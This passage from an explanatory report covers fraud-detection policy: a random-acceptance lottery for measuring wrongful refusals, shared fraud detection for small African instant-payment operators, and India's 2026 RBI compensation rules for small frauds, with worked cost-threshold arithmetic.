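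The bank can now estimate that about 94% of its borderline refusals were honest applicants. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 92.5% and 95.5%, or 37,000 to 38,200 of the 40,000. If the bank also accepted 945,000 honest applicants in the normal way, its false-positive rate is between 3.8% and 4.8%, depending on how many of the 10,000 highest scorers were honest.

The bank can use the same cases to train its next model. Each of the 1,000 stands for 40 similar people, so developers give it a weight of 40. Training on these cases breaks the loop in which each model learns the previous model's mistakes.

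At $200 each, the 60 frauds cost $12,000. Giving these customers restricted accounts that limit each fraud to $30 reduces the cost to $1,800. The limit could also change the bank's decision about everybody else. The bank would keep refusing a group in which 6% are fraudsters under the earlier 1% threshold, which assumed a $200 loss. With losses limited to $30, the threshold rises to just over 6%, and the bank itself would benefit slightly from accepting all 40,000.

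A sample of this size gives less precise estimates for small groups. If only 100 of the 1,000 have thin files and 94 of them are honest, the true honest share of that group could be from about 88% to 97%. To measure the treatment of thin-file applicants accurately, the bank would need to accept them at a higher rate and reduce their weights to match.

AML rules generally bar a bank from opening an account for someone it cannot identify or ignoring a real suspicion, so the lottery must exclude people who fail a legal requirement or match a sanctions list. A regulator could approve a trial in advance to protect the bank from a penalty for fraud it deliberately let through.

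A gang could exploit the lottery by applying repeatedly. If it submitted 400 false identities that all scored as borderline, the bank would accept about ten. The bank can make this harder by keeping the acceptance rate secret and giving each person and each phone only one chance.

The hardest objection is that the losses may fall on strangers. Someone whose savings pass through one of the 60 accounts never agreed to the experiment, so the bank should at least repay any victim in full. The bank could avoid the problem by having staff telephone a random sample of refused applicants and investigate each case properly. This method lets no fraud through, but it costs more per case, and the investigators will make some mistakes.

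### Shared detection for small providers

A small operator sees too little fraud to train a good model. At the accepted Pix rate, an operator that handles a million payments has 56 frauds to learn from, while 20 such operators that pool their data have about 1,100. Pooling also helps them notice a mule who holds accounts with several firms, and it spreads the cost, which matters when payments are small. Africa's instant-payment systems handled 71.4 billion transactions worth $1.8 trillion in 2025 (Lwanji, 2026, *Africa records 71.4bn instant payment transactions worth 1.8tri US dollars*), an average of about $25.

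*Mastercard partners with Mojaloop and AfricaNenda for trusted payments* (Gibson, 2026) describes a plan to share fraud detection by combining Mastercard's A2A Protect with free, open-source software for instant-payment systems, maintained by the non-profit Mojaloop Foundation. A2A Protect scores payments for risk, shares information on mule accounts and handles disputes. Mojaloop would offer it alongside Tazama, an open-source alternative. AfricaNenda, a non-profit that promotes inclusive instant payments, is working with Mastercard on policy and governance.

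The project is at an early stage. Onyeagoro (2026) reported in *Mastercard Partners With Mojaloop and AfricaNenda to Strengthen Instant Payments in Africa* at the end of September that Mastercard "will explore" how its product could fit, and nobody has published results or prices. Visa has a similar product, also called A2A Protect, which the Mojaloop Foundation's *Finternet, GFTN, IPA and Visa Support Growing Ecosystem* lists as a service for the same platform. The Mojaloop Foundation quotes Innovations for Poverty Action, another of its partners, on the need to learn what works and what the risks to consumers are.

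Whitehead (2026), in *MasterCard Adds AI Payment Protection*, considers the dispute service more significant than the fraud detection. The service would give victims protection similar to what card users have. It could also take complaints from people whose payments an operator wrongly stopped, if the designers include them. But returning money to whoever complains would harm the vegetable trader, who has already handed over her crates, so the service has to hear from the recipient too.

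Sharing lists can also spread mistakes. Suppose ten operators each wrongly list 0.1% of the country's honest customers as mules, and each lists different people. While the lists are separate, a person on one can use any of the other nine operators. If all ten operators refuse anyone on a combined list, 1% of honest customers cannot use any of them.

Operators can reduce this risk by treating another firm's flag as one signal among many. India's planned Digital Payment Intelligence Platform would take roughly this approach by giving the sender's bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment. A shared system also needs to remove old flags and send corrections to every member. Otherwise, a trader who clears her name with one operator will have to do it again with the rest.

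### Making banks pay for small frauds

From 1 January 2027, Indian banks will have to compensate many victims of small frauds even if the victims were careless. In June, RBI (2026) announced final directions for seven types of bank. The version for commercial banks replaces narrower rules on unauthorised transactions, according to Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* (2026).

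Under the Reserve Bank's 2026 directions for local area banks (a small class of regional lenders), a victim who lost up to ₹50,000 gets back 85% of her net loss, up to ₹25,000 (about $270). For a domestic fraud of ₹10,000, she receives ₹8,500. The Reserve Bank pays ₹6,500 of this, and her own bank and the bank that received the stolen money pay ₹1,000 each.

A victim can claim only once in her life, and she must report the fraud within five days to both her bank and the national cybercrime portal or helpline. These conditions discourage false claims and carelessness but will also exclude people who don't know the rules or who are defrauded twice.

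Other parts of the directions are more generous to customers. If the bank was at fault, the customer bears none of the loss, and the bank must prove any claim that she was to blame. It must normally decide a domestic case within 45 days. It also bears any unauthorised loss that occurs after she reports the fraud.

The definition of fraud may leave out many victims, however. It covers payments a criminal makes with stolen credentials and payments a customer approves under coercion or duress. Someone who pays a fake online shop has been deceived but not coerced, so it is unclear whether the definition covers them.

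The scheme should be affordable. Frauds of up to ₹50,000 make up only about 8% of the value of reported fraud in India, so even paying the full 85% on every one would cost less than ₹16 billion a year (about $170 million).

Banks' response will depend on their share of the loss. If the victim's bank bears 10% of the loss from a $200 fraud, missing it costs the bank $20. With a wrongful refusal again costing $2, the bank should stop payments with more than a 9% chance of being fraudulent. The compensation scheme covers only frauds in its first year, and RBI (2026) stated in March that the review would aim to raise the banks' share and reduce or end the RBI's own. If the two banks split the whole 85% equally, each would pay $85 and the threshold would fall to 2.3%, so they would stop more fraud but also more honest payments.

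The bank that receives stolen money has a similar reason to avoid customers who look risky. Suppose it earns $5 a year from a basic account, a mule account receives ten $200 frauds, and an applicant has a 1% chance of being a mule. If the bank must cover 10% of the losses, her expected cost is $2 and the bank accepts her. If it must cover 42.5%, her expected cost is $8.50 and the bank rejects her. But if it could detect a mule after the first fraud, her expected cost at the 42.5% share would fall to 85 cents and the bank would accept her. Liability therefore does the least harm to honest applicants where banks can monitor accounts effectively once they are open.

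Banks would also be less inclined to refuse people if wrongful stops cost them more. The directions for local area banks include no compensation for a customer stopped by mistake. If a bank owed her $10 each time, on top of its own $2 cost, its threshold under the larger share would rise from 2.3% to about 12%. Mistakes would be hard to prove, however, since a bank could avoid paying by never admitting one. A regulator could make compensation automatic whenever a bank releases a held payment without finding fraud, but banks might then release fewer payments. A fixed charge to the bank for each day of a hold, refunded only if it confirms fraud, would avoid that.
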